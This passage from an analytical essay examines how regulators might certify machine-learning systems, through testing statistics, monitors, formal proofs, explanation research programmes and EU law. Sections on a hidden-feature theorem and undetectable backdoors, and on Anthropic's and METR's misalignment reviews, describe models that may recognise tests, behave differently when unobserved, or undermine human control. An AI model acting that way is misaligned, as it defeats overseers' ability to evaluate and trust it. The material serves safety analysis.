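The last apartment tested whether people would correct a bad prediction. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and because the formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, the predicted price was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The difference was statistically clear but small, accounting for roughly 1 per cent of the variation between participants. In a repeat of the experiment with 750 new people and lower prices, the difference accounted for closer to 3 per cent. For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom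 and two bathrooms, the researchers found no significant difference in how far people departed from the model.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula gave people too much to look at. In their final experiment, they showed some participants a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. People also corrected the mistakes better in an experiment where they wrote down their own estimate before seeing the model. The participants were members of the public pricing flats, so the result may not carry over to specialists examining a model in their own field, like the doctors who were looking for problems when they spotted the asthma rule.

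Both remedies are easy enough to try in a cockpit or a clinic. A radiologist could record a diagnosis before seeing the model's answer. A pilot on final approach has no time for that, but the landing aid could warn her that the current image is unlike most of its training images, if its monitors can detect the difference. Daedalean could compare this warning with a heat map and with no explanation, using simulator approaches in which the runway is sometimes fifty metres out of place. The main results would be how many misplaced runways each group of pilots caught and how many good approaches they abandoned.

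## Whether testing can stand in for understanding

EASA could use simulator trials to measure how often pilots catch the landing aid's mistakes, but it also needs to know how often the network makes them. If no explanation of the network is reliable enough to predict this rate, engineers have to count failures in tests, and the rarer the failures must be, the more tests they need.

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of trials, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. After a clean run, an engineer can be 95 per cent confident that p is below the value that makes this chance 5 per cent:

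(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If the landing aid flies 3,000 test approaches without a wrong output, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this calculation the rule of three.

For airliners, regulators want no more than about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing would take about 3 billion hours without a failure. Flying day and night, one aircraft would need about 340,000 years, and a thousand aircraft would need 340. EASA thinks the landing aid could contribute to a hazardous failure at worst, for which the usual airliner limit is one in 10 million hours. Testing to that limit would take one aircraft about 3,400 years, though the limits for light aircraft are looser.

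Butler and Finelli pointed out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that nobody can test ordinary software to this standard either. Aviation authorities accept such software largely because developers trace every line of it to a requirement and inspectors can read it. Testing neural networks instead of understanding them would therefore mean relying on testing more than aviation ever has.

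The rule of three also applies only to independent trials. Suppose the network places the corners correctly in all 100,000 test pictures from 50 airfields. If its failures depend on an airfield's paint and tyre marks, the developers have effectively run closer to 50 trials than 100,000. The network could still fail at up to 6 per cent of airfields.

### What a large fleet can show

Road deaths are common enough for a large fleet to measure. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation started from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving non-stop at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring their death rate to within 20 per cent would take about 96 deaths. If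 the cars were as dangerous as human drivers, that would require 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving by the same hundred cars.

Fleets have grown a great deal since then. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had covered 271 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). By the company's own analysis of five US cities, its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82 per cent. That works out to about 185 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,026. Chance could easily move a count of 185 by 15 per cent either way, which is far too little to explain the gap.

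The human crash rate is harder to measure. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, calls the results promising but cautions that they depend on the method. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, adds that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study that Hughes discusses is independent of Waymo. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports the study's result as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. The advantage is smaller than in Waymo's analysis, but it would disappear only if the human figure were three times too high.

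The evidence on deaths is weaker. At the average US rate, 271 million miles would bring about three deaths, so even a record with none would barely show that Waymo is no worse than average. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo, and killed someone. The human death rate includes crashes like this, so a fair count for Waymo has to include it too. With one death counted, the distance needed to show that Waymo is no worse than average rises from 275 million miles to about 435 million. The best evidence so far is indirect, and comes from Waymo's report of 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse.

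These miles also span different versions of Waymo's software. Waymo drove 50 million of them in the last three months of the period. Suppose it replaced its software every month, so that each version drove about 17 million miles. That would be enough to check a version's injury crash rate, because human drivers would have about 63 injury crashes over that distance and Waymo, at its past rate, about 11. But a month without a death would show only that the new version's death rate was below about 16 times the human average.

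To count the older miles as well, Waymo would have to argue that the update made the car no worse at anything important. Engineers can get good evidence about past near-misses by replaying them in a simulator. For other situations, they have to claim that changing one part of the software did not affect the others, which is a claim about how the software works inside. The landing aid would change less often, since EASA's proposal bars learning in service, but far fewer aircraft would carry it. In both cases, most of the miles or flight hours accumulate after a regulator has allowed the system into service.

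### Good scores that do not carry over

A failure count is a good forecast only if conditions stay roughly the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) traces changes in a model's inputs to causes such as faulty equipment, a changed environment and biased sampling of the original data. Suppose the landing network gets 0.1 per cent of pictures wrong in clear air and 5 per cent in haze. If 2 per cent of the test pictures are hazy, its measured error rate is about 0.2 per cent. In a season when 30 per cent of approaches are hazy, its error rate rises to about 1.6 per cent. Engineers who know that haze matters can correct the forecast for it, but not for a condition that nobody recorded.

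More test data of the same kind won't reveal that a model relies on a cue that works in both the training and the test data but not elsewhere. Researchers call relying on such a cue shortcut learning. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues reported a case in *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* (2018). They trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34 per cent of the images were labelled as pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health, where about 1 per cent were. The network's AUC was 0.931 on held-back images from the same two places, but 0.815 on images from Indiana University's hospitals.

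A network could have achieved most of the higher score without using any information about the lungs. Simply ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gives an AUC of 0.861, and the researchers found that a network could identify where an image came from more than 99.9 per cent of the time. One clue was the metal marker that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray.

The test in Indiana revealed the drop without any explanation of the network, which supports the case for testing rather than explaining. It worked because Indiana's images lacked the link between hospital and disease. But the asthma rule could have passed a test at a new hospital if that hospital also sent asthmatics straight to intensive care.

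Networks trained on the same data can behave differently in use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 image networks that differed only in their random starting points. The networks were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pictures but differed much more on pixelated ones. Similarly, networks that read photographs of the retina performed alike on images from the kinds of camera used in training, but less alike on images from a new kind. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification, because the data and the test score don't determine which of these networks the training will produce.

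Approving Daedalean's training process is therefore not enough for a certifier, because a second run might produce a network that relies on different cues. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which measure performance under specific conditions that matter in use. The certifier should run these tests on the exact network that will fly. Like EASA's data checks, however, they cover only the conditions that someone thinks of.

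### A theorem about inputs nobody tests

Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, turn this worry into a theorem. Take a sound model with score s(x), and some feature v that is zero in every test case. For the landing aid, v could be 1 when the picture contains the large painted cross that marks a closed runway and 0 otherwise. Now build a second model with the score

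s′(x) = s(x) + W·v(x)

On every test picture v is 0, so the two models give identical outputs. Accuracy, calibration and anything else an evaluator computes from those outputs are also identical. In service, a picture with a cross shifts the second model's score by W, and the designer can make W as large as they like. No monitor given only the test results can distinguish the two models better than chance. Shakhovska and colleagues also prove a weaker version for features that are close to zero in the test data. They conclude that certification needs evidence about how the model reaches its decisions, and propose comparing the model's sensitivity to each input with a trusted reference.

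The theorem is correct, but it amounts to little more than saying that a test can't reveal behaviour on inputs it doesn't include. That is weak support for requiring explanations. A certifier who adds painted crosses to a few hundred pictures would find the second model's fault without looking inside it. Shakhovska and colleagues rule out this experiment by definition, because they count only results from the original test conditions. They also argue that, on those terms, nobody with access only to a supplier's interface can certify a model against such faults before deployment. But a certifier can usually send whatever pictures she likes through such an interface.

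The proposed remedy can also miss the fault. If W·v is replaced with W·max(0, v − 0.5), the new term is an ordinary neuron that stays off in every test picture. Small changes to v then have no effect on those pictures, so measuring sensitivity on them gives the same result for both models. Someone who reads the weights might still find the neuron. But in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest developer can hide a trigger that no practical test of a model's outputs will find. For some kinds of model, the trigger stays hidden even from people who can see every weight.

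Accidental faults are probably easier to find than deliberate ones, and an explanation can still suggest which unusual pictures to try.

### Proofs, monitors and backups

Formal verification replaces a sample of tests with a proof that covers every input in a range. The OR car's network computes max(0, c + r) − max(0, c + r − 1), where c and r are the strengths of the camera and radar signals, each between 0 and 1. An engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1, the value for full braking. A quick method works out the range of each term separately. The first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the method shows only that their difference lies between −1 and 2, which doesn't prove that the output stays at or below 1.

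An exact method lets the engineer check infinitely many inputs in two steps, one for each state of the second neuron. If c + r is at most 1, that neuron is off and the output is c + r, which is at most 1. If c + r is more than 1, the output is (c + r) − (c + r − 1), which is exactly 1.

A network with 300 neurons could have 2^300 combinations of neuron states. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a program that can skip most of them and applies it to networks of this size from an experimental collision-avoidance system for drones. The program proved, for instance, that for inputs within set ranges, some of the networks would never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching. It also found inputs for which networks violated other properties.

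Each of those networks has only five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed. The landing aid has 786,432, and nobody knows how to write "a runway with worn stripes" as a set of limits on pixel values. For a small enough network, engineers could prove that changing every pixel by up to two brightness levels never moves a predicted corner by more than one pixel. That proof would cover only one picture and its near copies, and it would not show that the predicted corner was in the right place.

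A monitor for unfamiliar inputs is easier to build. Hodge and colleagues use a traffic-sign reader made for Europe to illustrate what it must detect. A Chinese sign is outside the reader's operational design domain. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the training data contain too few examples of it. A third sign may have enough examples, but the model cannot recognise it because of the training settings the developers chose. A monitor that compares new pictures with the training data should detect the Chinese sign and may detect the rare one, but it will probably miss the third because that sign resembles the training pictures. The landing network's trouble with tyre marks would be of this third kind if its training pictures contained many tyre marks.

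Frequent false alarms can make a monitor useless. Suppose 1 approach in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the monitor catches 95 per cent of unfamiliar approaches but also flags 5 per cent of ordinary ones. In 100,000 approaches it would give 95 justified warnings and about 5,000 false ones, and pilots would soon ignore it. Monitors are more useful where a model can decline a case with little harm. Shakhovska and colleagues report that one of their monitors, which needs only unlabelled inputs, cut errors by 28 per cent when they used it to decide when a model should abstain.

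Simple backup systems limit the damage from faults that nobody has found. A short conventional program could compare the runway position reported by the landing network with the position given by satellite navigation and a map of runways, and turn off the display if the two differed by more than 30 metres. It would catch a runway placed 50 metres too far along, whatever the cause, and an inspector could trace every line of its code. But the program needs a satellite signal, and a pilot may value the landing aid most when that signal is missing, because the aid finds the runway using only a camera.

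A backup could also solve the statistical problem if it and the network fail independently, the same condition that applies to the network and its pilot. If the network gives a wrong position once in 10,000 approaches and the backup misses one wrong position in 100,000, multiplying the rates gives one undetected error in a billion approaches, and engineers could realistically test each part separately. Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), using 27 student-written versions of one program. Across a million test cases, several versions failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict. A backup that uses a different sensor and a different method is therefore more useful than a second neural network that uses the same image.

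Every backup needs something safe to do when it takes over. A pilot can abandon the approach, and a driverless car can usually stop. A hospital has no equally simple fallback for a doubtful diagnosis, other than asking a doctor to make the diagnosis.

### Misalignment that tests could not rule out

Large language models are harder to cover with any of these substitutes because people use them for almost anything. Lee and colleagues add that evaluators often have no stable ground truth to test against. Developers still have to decide whether such a model is safe enough to use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers, among other dangers, whether misaligned models, which behave in ways their developers did not intend, could cause a catastrophe. The company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes.

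Anthropic's argument is structured as a safety case. One of its main claims is that the company would very probably have noticed severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour. As evidence, the company cites its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, how it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. It acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and may be misaligned only in circumstances that are hard to find.

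The evaluation organisation METR assessed Anthropic's report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions.

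By the rule of three, Claude Sonnet 4.5's clean score in 100 scenarios would put its failure rate below 3 per cent if those scenarios were a fair sample of real use. The clean score was not enough, because the rate rose well above 3 per cent in some of the experiments where Anthropic suppressed the model's test awareness. The rule assumes that a system behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. That is a safe assumption for the landing aid, but whether it holds for a language model is one of the things the evaluator is trying to find out.

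More tests of the same kind would not remove this doubt. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether models might try to undermine human control, and that training may simply have taught them to do well on the tests companies report.

Experience outside the laboratory helps somewhat. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks are good evidence against frequent faults, but much weaker evidence against the possibility that a model misbehaves only when it has a rare opportunity to do serious damage.

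METR's October conclusion could also go out of date quickly, because it depends on what the models were unable to do. Anthropic says in its report's limitations that capabilities might change suddenly with scale. Such a change would remove METR's main reason for thinking the risk is low.

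## Whether publicly funded research is producing methods regulators can use

Since at least 2017, governments have funded research on explaining and approving learned models. A regulator can use the results by writing them into a requirement, or by accepting them as evidence that a developer has met one. Public programmes have produced more usable results on data and testing than on explanation.

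### DARPA's explanations for analysts and operators

The US defence research agency, DARPA, ran its Explainable AI programme from 2017 to 2021. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha define explainable AI as systems that can give their reasons, describe their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave. A certifier would also want to know how a system will behave, but DARPA had users in mind, such as an intelligence analyst deciding which of a system's alerts to pursue or an operator deciding which missions to give an autonomous vehicle.

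DARPA put the programme's cost for 2017 at $11.1 million. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2019) lists $17.4 million for 2018, $18.8 million for 2019 and a request for $26.1 million for 2020. If Congress granted the request, the first four years cost about $73 million. Charles River Analytics, which led one of the teams, valued its four-year contract at close to $8 million.

Eleven teams built systems that produce explanations of their decisions. Some altered deep networks to learn features people can name, some worked on readable models, and some approximated a black box with a simpler model, as LIME does. The Charles River team let users name a concept, then added it to the inputs or removed it and built a causal model of how the network's output changed. A twelfth team studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory did the evaluation.

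The evaluation plan was better than those of most later medical studies. People would do the same task using an explainable system with full, partial or no explanations, and using the best ordinary system that offers none. The comparison with an ordinary system matters because building in explanations can make a system less accurate. Suppose analysts get 70 per cent of cases right with an explainable system when its explanations are off, 76 per cent when they are on, and 78 per cent with the ordinary system. The explanations help, but the analysts still do better with the ordinary system.

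DARPA planned to measure users' satisfaction with explanations, their understanding of the system, their performance, and whether they trusted the system when they should. It did not plan a separate measure of whether explanations were faithful to how the system worked. A false but pleasant explanation could score well on satisfaction, though it ought to fail a test that asks users to predict what the system will do next.

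A team at Oregon State University compared saliency maps, explanations of the rewards an agent was pursuing, both together, and neither. None of the four options was clearly best. The researchers then gave people a set procedure for reviewing the agent's decisions, modelled on the army's after-action review. People who followed it found more of the flaws in the agent's reasoning and raised fewer false alarms. A regulator could require a similar procedure whatever explanation method the developer uses.

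Gunning and three colleagues published a retrospective on the programme in 2021. By then its researchers had run experiments with about 12,700 participants, most of them unsupervised. People preferred systems that explained their decisions. But explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough that they needed help, and the effort of interpreting explanations could make performance worse. Gunning and colleagues also report that explanations helped more when the AI was wrong. That can't be true of every task, since explanations did little to protect clinicians from biased advice in the study by Jabbour and colleagues.

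DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's web page from 2016, promised a final library of software that defence and commercial developers could build on, and the programme did leave a public toolkit, XAITK. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, is the closest thing the US military has to a safety regulator. Its *XAI* (2022) lists the programme's aims without mentioning any use of its methods. DARPA set out to help users and learned a good deal about them, but it did not investigate what evidence would get a system approved.

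### What EASA got from MLEAP

EASA's Machine Learning Application Approval project, MLEAP, ran for two years to May 2024 on a budget of €1,457,400, according to the agency's *Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP)*. Airbus Protect led it, with the French national metrology laboratory and the software company Numalis. EASA's *The research objectives and expected outcome* shows that the agency wanted "guarantees" on three subjects, none of which was explanation: whether a dataset is complete and representative, whether a model will perform as well on new data, and whether it stays accurate when its inputs are disturbed.

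The researchers tried methods on small practice datasets, then on larger ones, and finally on three aviation tasks: finding lightning strikes and dents in photographs of aircraft, reproducing the lookup tables of a collision-avoidance system for drones, and transcribing air traffic controllers' instructions despite noise and foreign accents. The target for transcription was to get no more than 10 per cent of words wrong. At that error rate, a ten-word instruction would be entirely correct only about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰) if errors are independent, so even a system that met the target could not be the only record of what a controller said.

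In the *MLEAP Final Report*, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether a dataset is complete and representative, but found no method that could isolate even some of them. The methods they tested "remain fuzzy in the information they provide", need an expert to interpret them, and gave no helpful results on speech data. The team also warns that some formulas that use the size of a network's weights to predict how well it will handle new data correlate negatively with the real result, so a developer who relied on one could pick the worse of two networks.

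Although MLEAP's results are not guarantees, EASA drew on the project's interim report for its 2024 concept paper, a year before the work was finished. The paper says EASA will use MLEAP, industry standards and discussions in real certification projects to fill in its accepted ways of meeting the paper's objectives. EASA staff can already cite the paper when they set conditions for a particular aircraft. MLEAP probably had this influence because EASA was its customer and assigned a member of its own staff to follow each technical task.

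Two earlier joint projects between EASA and Daedalean did look at explanation. Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* describes an aircraft-detection network that mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. Its training pictures showed the Robinson R66, whose rotor sits on a pylon with a similar triangular shape. A developer who knows this can add cones to the test pictures and measure how often the mistake occurs. EASA used findings from both projects in its first guidance on machine learning, but they contributed a set of objectives rather than a way to check explanations.

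### Toolboxes from European consortia

The Barcelona Supercomputing Center led the EU's SAFEXPLAIN project from 2022 to 2025. Its engineers extended the process that the car, rail and space industries already use for safety software to cover data and training. They also placed monitors and simpler backups around the neural network. They demonstrated the approach in systems that detect pedestrians, detect obstacles on railways and guide spacecraft during docking. The certification company exida was a partner but no regulator was, so a rail or vehicle authority would still have to be persuaded to accept the approach.

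France's Confiance.ai spent about €45 million between 2021 and 2024, with companies such as Airbus, Renault and Thales working alongside public laboratories. It produced an engineering method that covers specification through maintenance, and a catalogue of software tools, some of them for explaining machine-learning decisions. These help a company prepare an application, but the authority that receives it still has to decide what result from a tool would count as a pass.

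DEEL, a French and Canadian project on dependable and explainable learning, has released a free library of explanation methods and of measures for comparing them. Its researchers have also built networks whose output can't change faster than their input:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ ‖x − y‖

Suppose such a network reports an obstacle whenever its score is above zero, and it gives a picture a score of 0.8. Then no change to the picture smaller than 0.8 can make the network stop reporting the obstacle. An inspector can confirm the property from the weights, without relying on anyone's explanation.

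A distance of 0.8 allows very little change to a picture. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, brightening every value in one of the landing aid's pictures by 0.01 moves the picture a distance of 0.01 × √786,432, or about 8.9. A passing cloud would move it many times farther than the guarantee covers. The guarantee is more useful against someone who tampers with a few pixels.

### An air traffic controller with 8,320 parameters

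Project Bluebird in Britain treats a machine much like a trainee air traffic controller. The Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, which runs the UK's en route air traffic control, have built a simulation of the London control centre from the records of more than 20 million flights. They use it to train a network by trial and error to recommend turns and changes of altitude. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes the project's Machine Basic Training, an adaptation of the course NATS gives human trainees. Certified assessors grade a program on safety, controlling, planning and coordination, as they would a person.

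Assessors have used the course to test programs that follow rules or solve optimisation problems. The case study is inconsistent about whether the learned agent has passed it as well. It also describes a supervised trial with live traffic, but only as a scenario for discussion. Britain has no established route for certifying such an agent.

The network has two hidden layers of 64 neurons and about 8,320 parameters, which would print on twenty or so pages. Even so, the case study lists its explanation methods as "under investigation". One candidate uses a second network, which forecasts the total reward the agent can expect from the present situation *s*:

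V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + ...]

Each r is the reward at one time step, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A sudden fall in V could alert the human controller that the agent predicts trouble.

A fall in V, the agent's forecast of future reward, would not show which kind of penalty the agent expects. Suppose the agent loses 100 points if two aircraft come too close and 1 point for each minute an aircraft spends off its route. Ignoring the discount factor γ, a 10 per cent chance that two aircraft come too close lowers V by 10, and so does a harmless ten-minute detour that is certain to happen. Training a separate forecast for each kind of penalty would distinguish the two cases, and a controller could read the result in a second. That speed would be useful because the case study warns that long explanations compete with the traffic for a controller's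 attention. But each forecast would also come from a learned network, so somebody would have to check it against what actually happened.

### What Washington has asked for

*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, sets out a research agenda meant to connect machine learning with safety engineering. It lists lack of transparency among the worries about learned systems, but its first finding on regulation is that new standards, rules and testing methods are needed. It also finds that existing government guidance is not enough on its own for safety-critical systems.

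The committee wants manufacturers to show that a system is safe enough before it goes into broad use, so that regulators don't have to wait for an accident before they investigate. It suggests review boards like those that approve experiments on people. It also points out that medical imaging tools often win acceptance because a doctor stays responsible for the patient, whereas a safety system normally has to work without human intervention. If that is right, explanations for users can be only a small part of the evidence that a system is safe in aviation or on the roads.

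The White House gave explanation more prominence in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan says that developers often cannot explain why a large language model produced a particular output, and that this makes such models hard to use where lives are at stake. It recommends that DARPA lead a new programme on interpretability, control and robustness, together with the National Science Foundation and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The plan sets no budget or deadline for the programme, which makes it difficult to hold anyone to the recommendation. The Center tests models but does not license them. The experience of MLEAP suggests that the programme is more likely to produce something regulators can use if aviation or medical device authorities take part from the start.

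### Why adoption is slow

There is no agreed measure of whether an explanation is correct. In *Explainable AI*, Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) are enthusiastic about using explanations in certification, but warn that explanations can be illusory and need validated measures of faithfulness and stability. A common candidate is to remove the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measure how much the output changes. The tester has to replace those inputs with something, and one heat map may score better when the replacement is grey while another scores better when it is a blur. A standards committee would have to choose one replacement method and justify it.

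ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification that matches explanation methods to stakeholders' objectives, sets no minimum for how faithfully an explanation must reflect the model. A developer can therefore follow it and still submit a false explanation. ISO uses technical specifications for subjects not yet ready for a full international standard.

Scale is another obstacle. A language model with a billion parameters is about 120,000 times larger than Bluebird's agent. MLEAP's methods for checking data stopped working when the team moved from tables and images to speech. A certifier has little reason to assume that a method that worked in one of these demonstrations will work on the system she is assessing.

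Standards also take years to develop. The joint SAE and EUROCAE committee on learned components in aircraft began work in 2019. EASA was counting on the committee's standard, ED-324/ARP6983, when it published its 2024 concept paper, but the committee was still presenting a draft in 2025. According to the National Academies, standards and regulations are slow to develop, especially when several countries have to agree, and most safety rules require new tests whenever a manufacturer changes the system. The Academies' committee suggests guidance documents and supervised trials as stopgaps.

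The landing aid changes rarely enough to wait for a slow standard, but language models change too often. Korbak and colleagues recommended monitoring the chain of thought in 2025, and by the end of 2026 newer models had weakened the case for it. A committee that started drafting a standard for such monitoring when their paper appeared would probably still be working on it.

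## Whether a legal duty to explain can be enforced

Lawmakers have created duties to explain without a standard for what makes an explanation correct. An authority enforcing such a duty has to decide what the company must hand over, and then find out whether it is true.

### Three articles of the EU AI Act

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, concern systems it classes as high-risk. One group is systems for uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, credit scoring, policing and running the electricity supply. The other is products that already need safety approval from an outside body, such as many medical devices, when AI is the product itself or a safety component of it.

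Article 13 requires the developer to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its outputs and use them appropriately. The developer must also supply instructions that cover accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, any features that help explain an output. "Interpret" here means making sense of an output, not following the model's computation, so a black-box model can comply.

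Article 14, on human oversight, requires the developer to design the system so that the people supervising it can understand its limits, notice when they rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. These requirements are demanding if an authority takes them literally. Jabbour and colleagues' experiment with clinicians suggests that faithful explanations may not be enough to meet them, so only a trial with real users could show that a system complies.

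Neither article names an explanation method or sets a minimum for faithfulness. For most uses in Annex III, the developer carries out the compliance check itself. An authority that later disagreed would have to argue that the outputs were not interpretable enough, without an agreed threshold for interpretability.

Article 86, reproduced in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026), lets a person demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from an organisation that used the output of an Annex III system to make a decision about them. The right applies if the decision significantly affects them and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision.

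This right covers very little of what safety regulators deal with. It excludes the product group and one category of Annex III, critical infrastructure such as road traffic and the supply of water, gas and electricity. It also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. Górski concludes that this rules out credit scoring, because the EU's Consumer Credit Directive has its own rule. The right does still cover one safety use, emergency triage, which is in Annex III. If a hospital followed a triage model and sent home an asthmatic with pneumonia, the patient could ask the hospital to explain.

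The Act applies even less directly to the landing aid. Aircraft come under separate aviation law, and the Act only obliges the EU to take the high-risk requirements into account when writing aviation rules. EASA's November 2025 proposal is meant to do that.

No authority can enforce Articles 13 and 14 yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Courts are unlikely to interpret Article 86 before then, because it depends on the same high-risk classification.

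### A refused phone contract

The most detailed ruling on what an explanation must contain was made under an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them.

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused to start or renew a €10-a-month contract with a customer, identified in court papers as CK, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret exempted it from telling her more than it already had. On 23 October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law. The company had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic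 facts about her "equal weighting", which did not enable her to understand her score.

Suppose CK gets 90 points for age, 20 for address and 70 for sex, and her score is the average, 60. If she is told only that the three factors have equal weights, she can't tell that her address pulled the score down.

The court's decision was final, yet CK could not get it enforced. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that the company had done enough, although it had given her nothing new since the judgment. CK sued again. This time the Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert, who listed the minimum that the company should disclose:

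- the personal data behind each factor in the score
- the formula
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted CK to be able to check the explanation against a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. There was good reason to check it, because the company had told CK that her credit standing was very good, but the actual assessment was that she could not afford €10 a month.

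In February 2022 the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union how to interpret the GDPR. The Court of Justice answered in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), more than five years after the original order. It held that a person in CK's position can require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. The explanation must let her understand which of her data the company used and equip her to contest the decision. The complexity of the calculation doesn't excuse the company from this duty.

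The company also cannot just send her the algorithm. The judges held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. They suggested that a counterfactual explanation, which would tell her how far different data would have changed the result, might be enough. In the example above, the company could say that an address worth 80 points would have raised her score from 60 to 80.

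The word "actually" makes faithfulness a legal requirement, which neither Article 13 nor ISO's technical specification does. The judges added that Dun & Bradstreet must explain any difference between the actual assessment and the result it had given CK. But they did not adopt the expert's list or require an explanation that CK could check herself. Because several counterfactuals can be true at once, a company could also truthfully tell CK about her age and omit her address.

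Austrian law had excluded access, as a rule, where it would reveal a trade secret, but the Court of Justice held that a country may not settle the matter in advance. A company that believes an explanation would expose trade secrets or other people's data must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. In the United States, by contrast, Górski recounts that the judges in *Loomis v. Wisconsin* (2016) accepted an unexplained COMPAS score because the algorithm was proprietary and there were separate reasons for the decision.

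A note to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the Court does not decide the dispute itself. The Vienna court still had to work out what CK should receive.

### What the ruling would mean for a safety decision

The ruling concerns credit and personal data and does not bind anyone who certifies an aircraft. The right belongs to a person who is subject to a significant decision made solely by automated means. The landing aid makes no decision about any passenger, and the pilot decides whether to land.

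It is less clear whether some medical decisions count as automated. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, which the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* summarises, the same court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it. If a hospital's doctors nearly always followed a triage score, a patient could argue that the score was the decision, but a court would have to accept the comparison between a doctor and a phone company.

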